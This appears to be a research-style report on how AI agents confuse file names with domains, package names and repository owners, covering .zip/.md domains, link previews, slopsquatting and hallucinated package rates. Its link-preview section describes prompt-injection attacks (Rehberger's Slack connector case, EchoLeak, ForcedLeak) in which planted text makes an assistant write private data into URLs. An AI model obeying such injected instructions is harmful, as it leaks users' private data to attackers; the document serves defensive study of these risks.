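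The fourth test used names ending in .zip, .mov, .md, .py and five other endings that are also file types. Telegram linked all of them, as it already did with .zip when Talos checked in 2023. The other six services neither linked nor previewed .zip, and most linked or previewed only .info, although Gmail also linked .app. Messenger didn't link .py and .md names but still showed previews of the websites, which could make a reader think the sender had attached a file.

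The developers of the six apps must have excluded some file endings on purpose, each with their own list. Outdated lists don't explain why the apps skipped .zip. The fifth test tried endings of different ages, from .biz to .pizza, and none of the six apps linked .py, which has existed since 1991.

### Six domains as bait

To see what requests such domains receive, the researchers registered six .zip domains and recorded all web traffic to them for seven months, from February to September 2025. Two had plain names, metadata.zip and manifest.zip. The other four, including gitlab.zip and crowdstrike-hotfix.zip, came from the failed lookups. The researchers also registered metadata.rodeo and manifest.observer as controls, because no file type uses those endings.

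Any new domain attracts automated scanners that search for security holes, so most of the work lay in removing them.

| Filter | Requests left |
|---|---|
| None | 328,376 |
| Drop every network that also contacted a control domain | 187,665 |
| Keep only requests for the home page, the site's icon and similar items | 57,140 |
| Drop known bots and programming tools | 44,623 |
| Drop networks that had behaved like scanners elsewhere in the data | 31,567 |
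| Drop addresses that sent more than four requests in one second | 29,379 |

The researchers had recorded how each app identifies itself when someone clicks a link or the app fetches a preview, and they compared the remaining requests with those patterns. They could attribute 3,150 requests to an app, including 2,391 clicks in Telegram, but not the other 26,229 (89%). Some of those may well be real clicks, because WhatsApp, Gmail and Outlook open links in the phone's normal browser, which doesn't identify the app.

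The Telegram clicks are the best evidence of real confusion between file names and domains. Telegram fetches a preview only if the URL starts with http:// or https:// or ends with a slash, and the domains received just 16 Telegram previews. That suggests people were clicking on bare names like metadata.zip, written as a file name would be. Seven in ten of the IP addresses behind the clicks made exactly two requests, one for the page and one for its icon, as a person's browser does.

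Google's Android search app sent 1,804 requests, all for metadata.zip, from many places and at irregular times. The researchers assume people were searching their phones for a file. Another 85 requests came from Skype's preview service on Microsoft's network.

### What the experiment could not measure

The researchers say they couldn't determine whether anyone was abusing the confusion. They held the six domains themselves, so no attacker could use them, and they couldn't see what the holders of other .zip domains were doing.

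Some of the traffic also looks faked. More than half of the preview requests came from Vietnam, and most of those were labeled as coming from Messenger, although the researchers found no sign that Meta has servers there. Any program can label its requests as coming from another app, and the fingerprints depend largely on these labels.

The controls also provide no baseline for the 29,379 requests, because the first filter dropped every network that had contacted a control domain and so removed all control traffic. A third control domain, filtered the same way but not used to choose which networks to drop, would have shown how many requests an ordinary new domain still receives. Before filtering, each .zip domain drew about 55,000 requests on average and each control about 34,000. That difference is smaller than one might expect, and it may exist simply because scanners target a name like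 gitlab.zip more than one like metadata.rodeo.

The experiment provides very little evidence about AI agents in either direction. The filter in the fourth row of the table removed requests from curl, python-requests and similar tools, which made sense for a study of people and messaging apps. But an agent that fetches web pages by running commands or short scripts often uses those tools. If an agent had mistaken metadata.zip for a website and requested it with curl, the researchers would have discarded the request as a scanner's. An agent that used an ordinary browser might have passed every filter and looked like a person.

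The mistake is possible on a command line. *zip snip*, a demonstration from 2023, relied on a common download program that treats a bare name ending in .zip as a web address. Its example was a forum answer with a command that seemed to fetch source code from GitHub but fetched an altered copy from source-code.zip. The security analyst Will Dormann was amused by the idea of a victim who knew how to run the program but not what it did. Agents make such a victim more plausible because they run many commands and sometimes copy them from web pages. But a model may read the whole command more carefully than a hurried person would, and nobody has published a test of this trick on agents.

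The protections that Google and Lawrence cited are also mostly browser features. A script that downloads a file without a browser may get no Safe Browsing warning and may not require encryption.

### Why .md matters more for agents

Agents rarely need to open .zip files, but they constantly read .md files, whose ending is also Moldova's domain. It stands for Markdown, a simple text format used for most of the files that tell agents how to behave. The official Agent Skills site defines a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file with instructions for a particular task. AGENTS.md gives instructions for a whole project. *AGENTS.md speaks UNIX, and you should too* (Hurier) describes using it to explain where to edit, how to check the work and what to leave alone. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has its own version, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md in folders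 that have no CLAUDE.md (Sarajčić, 2026, *I don't want AGENTS.md*).

An agent expects to follow the instructions in these files. If it read a web page in place of one, the page's owner could give it instructions without disguising them. The files also have the same names in every project, so a single .md domain could in principle catch mistakes from thousands of projects, whereas someone who registered photos.zip would catch only the few people with a file of that name.

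The usual way of loading these files is fairly safe because Claude Code looks for AGENTS.md in a folder, so the model doesn't have to interpret the name. The risk comes later, when a user writes "check what AGENTS.md says about tests" or one file mentions another, and the model passes the bare name to a tool that fetches web pages.

Ordinary software caused the documented cases of .md confusion. Duivenvoorde (2023) complained on Atlassian's forum that the project tracker Jira had turned "README.md" in a comment into a link to an unrelated careers site. The owner of readme.md had redirected it there, and Jira had followed the redirect. Users of the forum software Discourse described the same problem in *Automatic link creation for non-tld*, where someone pointed out that README.md is a valid domain name.

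One case does involve an AI assistant, the open-source agent OpenClaw, which people can talk to through chat apps such as Telegram. When it mentioned README.md in a reply, Telegram showed a preview of whatever website had that name. The model had written the file name correctly and did not cause the mistake. According to the code change *fix(telegram): auto-wrap .md file references in backticks to prevent URL previews*, OpenClaw's text formatter added http:// to the file name, and Telegram then linked any names the formatter had missed.

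Some people want the same name to serve as both a domain and a filename. A page on md2md.md, *why .md is the top domain for ai agents*, asks any agent that reads it to save the page as a local file called md2md.md and fetch a new copy every hour. This is convenient for documentation, but it lets the domain's owner change a file on the agent's machine at any time. If the domain lapses, its next owner gets the same access.

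An agent could plausibly open a .md website instead of a local instruction file, but nobody seems to have published a case of this. *Unpacking .zip* lists .md among eleven endings where confusion is most likely, because the file type is popular and the domain is not. But its researchers registered only .zip names, and they warn that their results may not apply to .md or .py.

### A list of endings that software should never link

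The researchers propose a universal list of top-level domains that apps should not auto-link. They would also like ICANN to reconsider how it approves domain endings that match file types if later studies find confusion on a larger scale.

The case for such a list is strong for .zip and .mov. Even Lawrence supported leaving them out, and six of the seven apps already skip .zip, so a shared list would mostly affect Telegram. Owners of real .zip sites would lose very little, since they could still put https:// in front of the address.

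Other endings are harder to handle. Four of the eleven that the researchers identified are country domains: .md, .py, .do (the Dominican Republic) and .sb (Solomon Islands). They qualify partly because relatively few websites use them, largely because those countries are small. Perl files end in .pl, but .pl isn't on the list because Poland has too many websites. A universal rule would therefore make addresses less convenient for people in small countries, while people in large ones would keep their links. OpenClaw's developers made a similar compromise in their fix, which covers .md, .py and .sh but leaves out .ai and .io because so many real companies use those.

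Apps could avoid the unfairness by considering context. README.md is almost always a file in a programming forum, while a name ending in .md is probably a website in a Moldovan news group. Discourse lets each site's owner choose which endings to link. Writers can also put file names in backticks, which Markdown uses to mark code, so that the software doesn't turn them into links. Agents can do this more consistently than people, but it only works if the app receiving the message supports Markdown.

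A list would also miss much of the confusion in the study. The firmware lookups and the searches from Android phones almost certainly didn't start with a link in a message, and neither does a request from an agent that types a file name into a download command. In those cases, the program making the request would have to reject bare names and require a full address that starts with https://.

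## What happens when software opens a link that nobody clicked?

An AI agent can trigger a web request just by writing a reply. If it replies through a chat program such as Telegram or Slack, the program may turn part of the reply into a link and fetch the linked page to show a preview, even though the agent didn't request the page and the user didn't click the link.

A file name like README.md usually produces an irrelevant preview under the message. But researchers have also used previews to extract private data from agents' conversations by tricking an agent into writing a link that contained the data.

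### How a program decides what is a link

Linking software follows a few fixed rules and takes no account of what the sentence means. The documentation for markdown-it's *linkify-it*, a widely used library, describes a typical set. With its default settings, the library works roughly like this:

1. It looks for text that starts with a scheme, the part of an address before the domain name, such as https://. That text becomes a link whatever its ending.
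2. It also looks for names that contain a dot but have no scheme. The library calls these "fuzzy" links, and developers can switch them off.
3. It checks the ending of each bare name. Two-letter country endings pass, as do a few longer ones such as .com, .org and .museum.
4. It turns each name that passes into a link and adds http:// to the address.

The file names notes.md and setup.py become links because their endings have two letters. The name report.zip stays plain text unless a developer loads the full list of top-level domains, perhaps to make newer websites link properly. The check on endings is meant to prevent false matches, but loading the full list turns more file names into links.

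GitHub is stricter and links only text that starts with a scheme or "www.", according to py-gfm's *gfm.autolink*, the manual for a Python add-on that imitates GitHub's formatting. Slack also requires a scheme before it will show a preview, and its developer guide, *Unfurling links in messages*, calls bare domain names "decidedly ambiguous". The tests in *Unpacking .zip* showed that Telegram links almost anything.

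| Text in the message | markdown-it (default) | GitHub | Telegram | Slack (previews only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| example.com | Link | Plain text | Link | No preview |
| notes.md | Link | Plain text | Link | No preview |
| setup.py | Link | Plain text | Link | No preview |
| report.zip | Plain text | Plain text | Link | No preview |
| https://notes.md | Link | Link | Link, preview possible | Preview possible |

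A message often passes through more than one of these programs, and a later one may link what an earlier one left alone.

### From an agent's reply to a stranger's server

The OpenClaw agent's trouble with README.md shows each step from filename to action. Suppose that in early 2026 the agent told its user on Telegram, "I've updated README.md."

1. The model wrote the reply, with README.md as ordinary text.
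2. OpenClaw's formatter, which used markdown-it, turned the name into a link to http://README.md.
3. OpenClaw sent the message to Telegram.
4. Telegram's preview service looked up readme.md in the domain name system.
5. The service requested the page from whatever machine the domain's holder had chosen.
6. Telegram showed the page's title or picture under the agent's reply.

The second step was probably the main cause, since Telegram doesn't normally preview a bare file name, but the formatter had added a scheme. According to *fix(telegram): auto-wrap .md file references in backticks to prevent URL previews*, names such as HEARTBEAT.md and backup.sh caused the same problem, and the previews came from domain registrars, the companies that sell domain names. Somebody had probably registered the names without building a website.

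| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Telegram | Nothing new, since it was already delivering the message |
| DNS operators, including the .md registry | That somebody's software looked up readme.md (stored answers hide some lookups) |
| The holder of readme.md | The full address requested, the time, and which chat service asked |
| The user | Whatever title and picture the holder has chosen |
| The agent | Normally nothing, because it made no request and got no result |

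The holder can usually identify the chat service from the request's label, which contains "TelegramBot" for Telegram and "Slackbot-LinkExpanding" for Slack. The holder doesn't receive the rest of the message.

An accidental link therefore usually reveals very little, such as that somebody mentioned a README, which nearly every software project has. The filename of a confidential draft would reveal more, but probably only to the DNS operators, because it's unlikely that anyone has registered that name as a domain. The preview may matter more, because the user may assume the agent put it there.

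Slack shows no preview when a link's visible text is just the address without its scheme, so that people can mention a website without filling the channel with pictures. This rule also covers file names that a formatter has turned into links, such as README.md linked to http://README.md. Slack may still request the address, however. Its guide says that its servers must fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content is there, and it doesn't say whether the rule prevents the fetch as well as the preview.

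### Links that an attacker induces

A web address can carry extra text after the domain name, which is how a search engine receives a search term. If that text is a password or a line from a private conversation, whoever runs the server can read it in the request log. An attacker can exploit this by putting a prompt injection in something the agent will read, to get the agent to write a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address. Unless software previews the link, the attacker still needs the user to click it.

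The security researcher Johann Rehberger warned in August 2024 that link previews remove this last obstacle. In his Embrace The Red post *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* ("unfurling" is Slack's word for expanding a link into a preview), he describes posting a link to his own website through a Slack app and finding a request from Slack in the server's log. An attacker could induce a chatbot that reads web pages to post such a link containing earlier parts of the conversation.

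He found the weakness in a real product the next year. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* concerns a connector that Anthropic published to let agents read and post in Slack. An administrator could restrict it to posting in a single private channel, and a user might then reasonably let the agent post without asking for approval each time. But Slack's servers still fetched any link the agent posted there, so data could leave the company. In one demonstration, Rehberger asked Claude to summarize a document, and instructions in the document made Claude copy a message from another channel into a link. In another, the agent leaked a secret key from a developer's settings file.

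Rehberger reported this to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later, possibly for unrelated reasons. The company did not plan to fix the connector, although people were still downloading it about 14,000 times a week.

In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that the problem also affected the personal agents people had begun to run through chat apps. Its report *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw on Telegram was exposed by default, so data could leak as soon as the agent replied. The company also set up a website where people could test their own combinations of agent and app. The site recorded each preview request, and visitors could report which agent had caused it.

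TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the affected combinations. Rankiteo's *AI agents can spill secrets via malicious link previews*, which draws on a report in The Register, adds Discord with OpenClaw and Slack with the bot for Cursor, a coding tool. It describes Claude in Slack and OpenClaw on WhatsApp as less vulnerable. Volunteers chose what to test, so the results don't measure how common the weakness is. The test site checked only whether an app fetches a link that the agent has written, which is the second half of an attack. How easily an attacker can get the agent to write the link depends on the model and on what the agent reads.

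OpenClaw fixed its file name problem that same month, but the fix deliberately leaves real web addresses as links, so it doesn't protect against this attack. In August 2026, the *Telegram* page of OpenClaw's documentation still described link previews as "on by default".

### Images that load by themselves

An AI assistant can leak data the same way without a chat program if its own window displays images from the web, because the window has to request each image from an address that can contain private data. The programmer Simon Willison, in *41 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, describes two cases from 2025 in which the companies had already tried to prevent such leaks.

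The first, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an email could get the assistant to put private data into an image address. Microsoft loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites would forward requests to any address. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

The second, ForcedLeak, affected Salesforce's Agentforce. An attacker could put instructions in a web form for potential customers, and the agent would follow them when an employee asked about that customer. Salesforce had a list of approved image domains, but the registration of one had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and received customer data in their server log. The list was presumably right when Salesforce wrote it, but became dangerous once anyone could register a domain on it. Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the links its agent could produce.

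The induced leaks were all demonstrations by researchers, and none of their reports describes a theft from a real victim. The accidental links turned up in ordinary use, but nobody has reported any harm from one.

### Three remedies and their costs

Developers can format file names as code, as OpenClaw did to fix its problem. When a formatter turns a bare file name into a link, OpenClaw's software now removes the link and marks the name as code so that Telegram won't link it again.

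This was harder than it sounds. Telegram could still treat the end of "R&D.md" as a web address, for example, so the developers added a rule for single letters left over after a symbol. They also had to distinguish v1.0/README.md, which is a file in a folder, from example.com/README.md, which is a page on a website. The fix ended up with 57 tests. It causes users a fairly small inconvenience. If the agent mentions a real Moldovan website without writing https://, they have to copy the address instead of clicking it.

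A simpler rule is to link only text that includes a scheme, such as https://. In markdown-it this means switching off one option, and nobody has to maintain a list of endings. But example.com would no longer be clickable, which would annoy people who type addresses by hand. This should matter less for agents, since a developer can instruct a model to write addresses in full. The rule only works if every program that handles the message follows it. If OpenClaw's formatter had left README.md alone, Telegram would still have linked it, though probably without a preview.

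Neither of these remedies stops an induced link, because an attacker can include the scheme. Switching off previews for the agent's messages works against both kinds of link. To stop Slack from fetching a link, a developer has to turn off two settings on each message, one for ordinary pages and one for images, video and audio. Slack now advises developers to consider doing this for any message that a language model wrote. OpenClaw has a single setting for switching off previews in Telegram.

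Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains that users can hide previews in their own preferences. This is unlikely to stop the leak, because Slack would still have to fetch the pages to show previews to other people in the channel.

Without previews, people lose the titles and pictures that help them decide whether to open a link. This loss matters much more when an agent mostly returns search results than when it mostly reports on code. PromptArmor wants chat companies to offer the setting for individual chats and channels, so that people could keep previews in conversations without an agent. Turning previews off also leaves the link in the message, and a user who clicks it will still send the data.

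Rehberger suggests turning previews off by default and, for finer control, approving particular domains. A company could then keep previews for its own document store and issue tracker. It would also need to check regularly that it still controls every domain on the list, as ForcedLeak showed.

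## How often do models invent package names, and does anyone register them?

Installing the wrong package is more dangerous than opening the wrong link, which usually does little damage because the software only fetches a page. A package contains code that usually runs with all the access of the person or agent that installed it. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and a stranger can then publish packages under those names.

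Two large studies have measured how often models invent package names. In 2024, commercial models invented about 5% of the package names they recommended, and open models about 22%. Five newer models tested in April 2026 invented between 3.6% and 5.0%. People registered about 1% of those invented names within six months.

### From a bare name to running code

An agent that needs the web framework Falcon might run `pip install falcon`. The manual for pip, Python's standard installer, describes roughly these steps:

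1. pip checks whether "falcon" is a web address, or a folder or file on the machine. If it is none of these, pip treats it as a package name.
2. It looks up the name on PyPI and in any other registry in its settings.
3. It picks the latest version that fits the request.
4. It does the same for every other package that Falcon needs.
5. It builds any package that comes as source code, and then installs everything.

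A publisher's code can run when the package is built, before anyone uses it, or else when a program first loads the package. PyPI and npm don't review first uploads, so by default only the name connects what the user wanted with the code that runs.

### Three kinds of wrong name

Typosquatting means registering a name a letter or two away from a popular package's name and waiting for people to mistype the popular one. Nikolai Tschacher studied it in his 2016 master's thesis, *Typosquatting in programming language package managers*. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, cite a count of more than 1,200 attacks over six years that relied on confusing package names, including typosquatting.

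In dependency confusion, the user or program has the right name, but the name exists in two registries. Many companies keep a private registry for their own packages and use the public one for everything else. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described getting his code to run inside more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, by publishing packages with the same names as their internal ones. He had found the names in leaked configuration files, error messages and public repositories. The companies paid him over $130,000 in rewards.

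Birsan's method relied on how installers choose between versions. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, gives the example of an internal package, acme-utils, at version 1.2.0. An attacker publishes a different package under the same name on the public registry, as version 99.0.0. The installer finds both and may choose the public one because its version number is higher.

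pip still works this way for anyone who adds a second registry. "There is no priority in the locations that are searched," according to its manual, and the best version wins. The manual also assumes that copies of the same version from different places are interchangeable. This is reasonable when one registry mirrors another, but not when two packages merely share a name. Attackers exploited this against the machine learning project PyTorch, which kept a package called torchtriton in its own registry and had not claimed the name on PyPI. Somebody else claimed it and published a malicious version.

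Accounts differ somewhat on who was at fault. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* classifies the cause of Birsan's finding as closest to negligence, because it lay in how companies had configured their tools. Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, a proposal to change how Python's registries work, puts more of the blame on installers, which merge separate namespaces into one unless the user takes extra steps to prevent it. Stufft's explanation seems to fit the facts better, since a company could write every name correctly and still receive a stranger's package. On npm, companies can avoid the problem with a scope, a prefix such as @acme/ that only its owner can publish under, as GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) recommends.

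Slopsquatting means registering a package name that a model has invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 once wrote a program that loaded an invented package, @opentelemetry/auto, alongside the real @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node. Outsiders can't register that invented name because the @opentelemetry scope already has an owner. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025, while discussing with Nesbitt what package registries could learn from their logs of failed lookups. An attacker who obtained those logs could use them to choose names to register.

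Slopsquatting takes less work than the older attacks. A typosquatter has to guess how people will mistype a name, and Birsan had to research each company separately. A slopsquatter can ask a model ordinary programming questions and note which packages in its answers don't exist. The 2026 study collected nearly 200,000 answers for about $1,160.

The attacks could also overlap. Nesbitt suggests that a model trained on leaked company code might recommend the name of a real internal package, which an attacker could register publicly without researching the company. This is speculative, and Nesbitt knew of no such case. A model told to imagine a new employee at the payments company Stripe did produce plausible names for internal packages, but nothing shows that Stripe uses them.

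### Import names and package names

A Python program can also contain a name that isn't on PyPI and still be correct, because the name in an import statement may differ from the name of the package it loads. For example, people install the image library Pillow with `pip install pillow`, but their programs load it with `import PIL`. Pillow began as a modified copy of an older library called PIL and kept the import name so that existing programs would still work. Similarly, `import cv2` loads the package opencv-python.

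The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that a package's name on PyPI matches its import name only by convention. Package names on PyPI must be unique, but several packages can provide the same import name. The guide warns against installing a package called `foo` just because a program contains `import foo`, since the package of that name may be unrelated or malicious.

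An agent could easily mistake a module's name for the name of the package that provides it. If a program correctly imports cv2 but fails because the module is missing, the obvious command is `pip install cv2`, which installs whatever somebody has published under that name.

Import names can also lead researchers to count correct code as a mistake. *Names Can Hurt* describes an early detector that still flagged suspicious names in 79% of its test cases after the model had a chance to retry. Some of these were abbreviations or ordinary English words that the detector had mistaken for packages. The figure fell to 57% once the detector parsed code properly, and to 30% once it also had a list of 24 import names. The test prompts overlapped but weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. Even the final results list pkg-resources as an invented package, although a module called pkg_resources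 long came with setuptools, one of Python's basic packaging tools.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on Python and 14 of them on JavaScript. Half of their prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples.

Import statements don't reliably identify packages, so the researchers collected names in three other ways. They took the names from any install commands in the answer, though only 7% of answers had one. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, and separately asked which packages would help with the original question. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from January 2024 lists of all PyPI and npm packages.

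The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, had the highest, at 26% in Python and 36% in JavaScript.

Many of the mistakes were repeatable. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can therefore find the names a model repeats by asking the same question several times. However, 81% of the different invented names came from only one model, even though several of the models were closely related.

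Only 13% of the invented Python names were simple misspellings, within two character changes of a real package, and almost half were at least six changes away. A tool that looks for typosquatting would therefore miss most of them. About 9% were real JavaScript packages that a model had recommended for Python. Only 0.17% were packages that had once existed and since disappeared, so outdated training data probably wasn't a major cause.

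These rates could be too low or too high. If squatters had already registered some invented names by January 2024, the researchers counted those names as real. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that tests of this kind can also overstate the rate in Python by up to 9.4 percentage points, because models sometimes list modules such as os and json, which come with Python and so don't appear on PyPI. They measured this in small open models, so the average for open models in 2024 is probably somewhat too high, though their work doesn't show by how much.

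The choice of method can greatly affect the measured rate. An earlier test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues found 5.76% and 4.05% in Python.

### Five newer models

In April 2026 the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov put the same questions to five newer models, once each, and collected 199,840 answers. The results appear in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, whose fourth version, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier numbers.

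| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names per mention but the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code almost a third of the time. The rate per mention is better for comparison with 2024, because Spracklen and colleagues used it then.

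Overall, the best of these models did no better on that measure than GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier. The newer models did better in JavaScript, where they invented 1.7 to 2.9% of names compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 4.00%, but worse in Python, where they invented 4.4 to 6.0% compared with its 3.59%. Churilov suggests that Python names are harder to guess because they follow several conventions and often differ from the import names, but didn't test this.

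The two studies also collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements, and got fewer than one per answer on average. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for lists of packages, and got almost four names per code sample. When asked for a list, a model may include less certain guesses. The difference may not have mattered much for Python, since OpenAI's 2024 models invented names in install commands about as often as they did overall. Still, it could easily account for a small rise or fall between the two studies.

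Churilov also reports that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared among frontier models. This finding is based on one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study. It is weak evidence about the small models people run on their own computers.

### The names that all five models invent

The five models in the study had 104 invented package names in common. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they account for about 42% of the times a model used an invented name. An attacker who registered one of the 104 could reach users of all four companies' models.

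Churilov offers two explanations. The models probably learned from many of the same web pages, some of which call packages by informal names. They may also extend a naming pattern too far. For example, the web framework Ember has modules with names like @ember/service, which look like separate npm packages but are included in Ember's main package.

An attacker can't register all 104 names. Four are in Ember's scope, which outsiders can't use, and PyPI blocks some names. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed an earlier version of the list and judged 53 names available. Nobody has published a new count for the corrected list.

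### Why the numbers changed

The first three versions of the study compared names with package lists from 2025. Some packages that models mentioned in April 2026 were newer than the lists, so those versions wrongly counted them as invented.

For the fourth version, Churilov looked up every remaining name on the live registries on 7 and 8 November 2026. Churilov checked each name in two ways (for npm, one of them was a separate Google service) and repeated both checks at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups returned "not found". If the package did exist, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer, and still counted the name as invented if the package was created after the answer.

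The largest correction concerned import names, which earlier versions had treated as package names, so a correct line such as `import PIL` could count as an error. The new version uses a public list that matches about 1,157 import names to their packages. It no longer counts a listed name as a mistake if the name appeared only in import statements and its package exists. A name that a model also put in an install command is still a possible error, because the command would fetch whatever package has that exact name.

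The rates fell by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions, for example, fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed were correct import names. The original count of names shared by all five models was 127, but the stored data contained 139. Churilov dropped 35 of those, leaving 104, and 26 of the dropped names had appeared only in correct import statements.

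Some errors probably remain. The list of import names doesn't cover rare packages, so some correct code may still count as wrong. The live check may also have missed real mistakes, because it cleared 161 names that matched existing packages, and some of those packages could be squats that people registered before the test.

### Who registers the names?

Of the 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months. One was an npm package with malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and a third was a placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation. The other 22 contained files that Churilov didn't inspect, so anywhere from one to 23 of the packages could be malicious. Some of the people who registered them may have been researchers or defenders.

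The study also accidentally tested whether publishing invented names attracts squatters. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the shared names privately to PyPI and Socket. The next day, Churilov mistakenly put the full list in a public code repository, where it stayed until November. Most of the other invented names remained private.

Publishing the invented names had no detectable effect on whether people registered them. People registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both cases. The main comparison was stricter and used unpublished names that exactly four models had invented, matched for length and frequency. In that comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

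This is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe. The groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. Few attackers may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. An interested attacker could also cheaply produce a similar list without Churilov's.

At least 23 of the names that models suggest had belonged to packages that the registries removed as malware, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. npm has put its own placeholders under its 13 names, which should stop anyone from reusing them while the placeholders remain. The ten PyPI packages are gone, and whether someone could register their names again depends on PyPI's rules and its list of prohibited names.

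Some of the malware in these 23 cases may have been aimed at people who mistyped a name or confused an import name with a package name, and the models may make the same mistakes as people. The cases therefore don't show 23 successful slopsquatting attacks. The practical risk is similar, though, because a user who followed the model's suggestion while the malware was available would have installed it.

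There is also some evidence that people follow such suggestions. Spracklen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Lanyado published a package under an invented name and found that people downloaded it and other software came to depend on it. Invented names can also spread through instructions written for agents, as react-codeshift did.

### What the tests leave out

The 2026 study reused questions from 2024 to make the results directly comparable. Those questions have been public since January 2025, and the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make the rates look lower. The questions also don't cover software that appeared after the original study, which could matter because the 2024 models invented more names when asked about recent topics.

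In the 2026 study, the models also invented about twice as many names per mention on questions written by a language model as on those from Stack Overflow. Djire and colleagues found that adding fake package names to a prompt raised the rate of invented names by up to 45 percentage points in small models. An agent could encounter such names in a web page or a project's documentation even if its user never typed one.

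The models also had little chance to check their work. Churilov ran both Claude models without extended thinking, a setting that lets them reason at length before answering, and ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money. The models couldn't search the web or look up a package in any of the tests. Some models might catch many of their own mistakes if asked, since three of the four that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real packages from invented ones more than 75% of the time.

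An agent that can run commands can also catch an invented package name, as long as nobody has registered it, because the install fails with an error. The agent can then look for the right package. The rate at which models invent names therefore probably overstates how often agents install the wrong package.

An agent may also guess again after the error. In *Names Can Hurt*, a small model got a second attempt whenever its first answer contained a suspicious name, and produced a clean answer in 28 of 114 cases. A larger model from the same family then fixed 14 of 85 remaining cases. Neither model could search for the correct package, so an agent with web access should do better.

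These results don't show whether the models the companies have released since April 2026 invent fewer names. The rates in 2024 and 2026 were similar, which is a reason not to assume they do. But both sets of tests measured what models write from memory, and a newer agent may rely on memory much less.

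## What does an agent do when it is given a project's name but not its owner?

Cloning a repository from GitHub requires its owner's handle as well as its name, whereas installing a package from PyPI requires only the name. An agent asked to "clone librepods" therefore has to supply the handle itself, either from the model's memory or by looking it up.

Spira and colleagues tested how well AI models identify a project's owner from memory and with a web search. Six models answering from memory named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for recent projects. When one coding assistant searched the web first, it reached the right repository 93.4% of the time. But assistants often skip the search, and even a correct handle can lead to a stranger's code if someone else has since taken it over.

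### What models remember about owners

The researchers picked ten repositories from 2025 that had appeared on GitHub's trending list, and five famous ones from 2013 to 2018. They asked the six models from their librepods test for a command to clone each one, again 100 times per model and without tools.

The models' answers were wrong 0.9% of the time for the old repositories and an average of 92.4% of the time for the recent ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model never named the right owner.

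The likely reason is that the recent projects were missing from the training data. Claude Opus 4.5 always gave the right owner for ui-tars-desktop and Archon, the two oldest projects in the recent group (January and February 2025). But the projects in the old group are also far more popular. Each has over 180,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), while most of the recent ones have between 8,000 and 51,000. The study didn't include old, obscure projects, and models might do badly on those too.

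Newer models' training data will probably include the owners of these ten projects, but it won't include the owners of projects that become popular after training ends, which are the ones people are most likely to be trying out.

In 27% of the answers about recent projects (1,602 of 6,000), the account named as the owner didn't exist, so anyone could have created it. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% depending on the project. Many other answers named a real account that had nothing to do with the project. For example, Opus 4.5 attributed vibe-kanban to Anthropic's GitHub account in all 100 answers. A command that uses that account as the owner fails, and only Anthropic could make it work.

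Some wrong answers lead to real software. When asked for oh-my-opencode, Opus 4.5 gave the address of ohmyzsh, a popular but unrelated project, 98 times out of 100. No attacker is involved in this case, but the user still gets the wrong program.

### What changes when the agent can search

The researchers then gave the ten recent names to two coding assistants that can search the web, Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI. Both run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

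| Setting | Runs that searched | Wrong repository, as a share of addresses given |
|---|---|---|
| Six models from memory, no assistant | None | 92.4% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 82% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |
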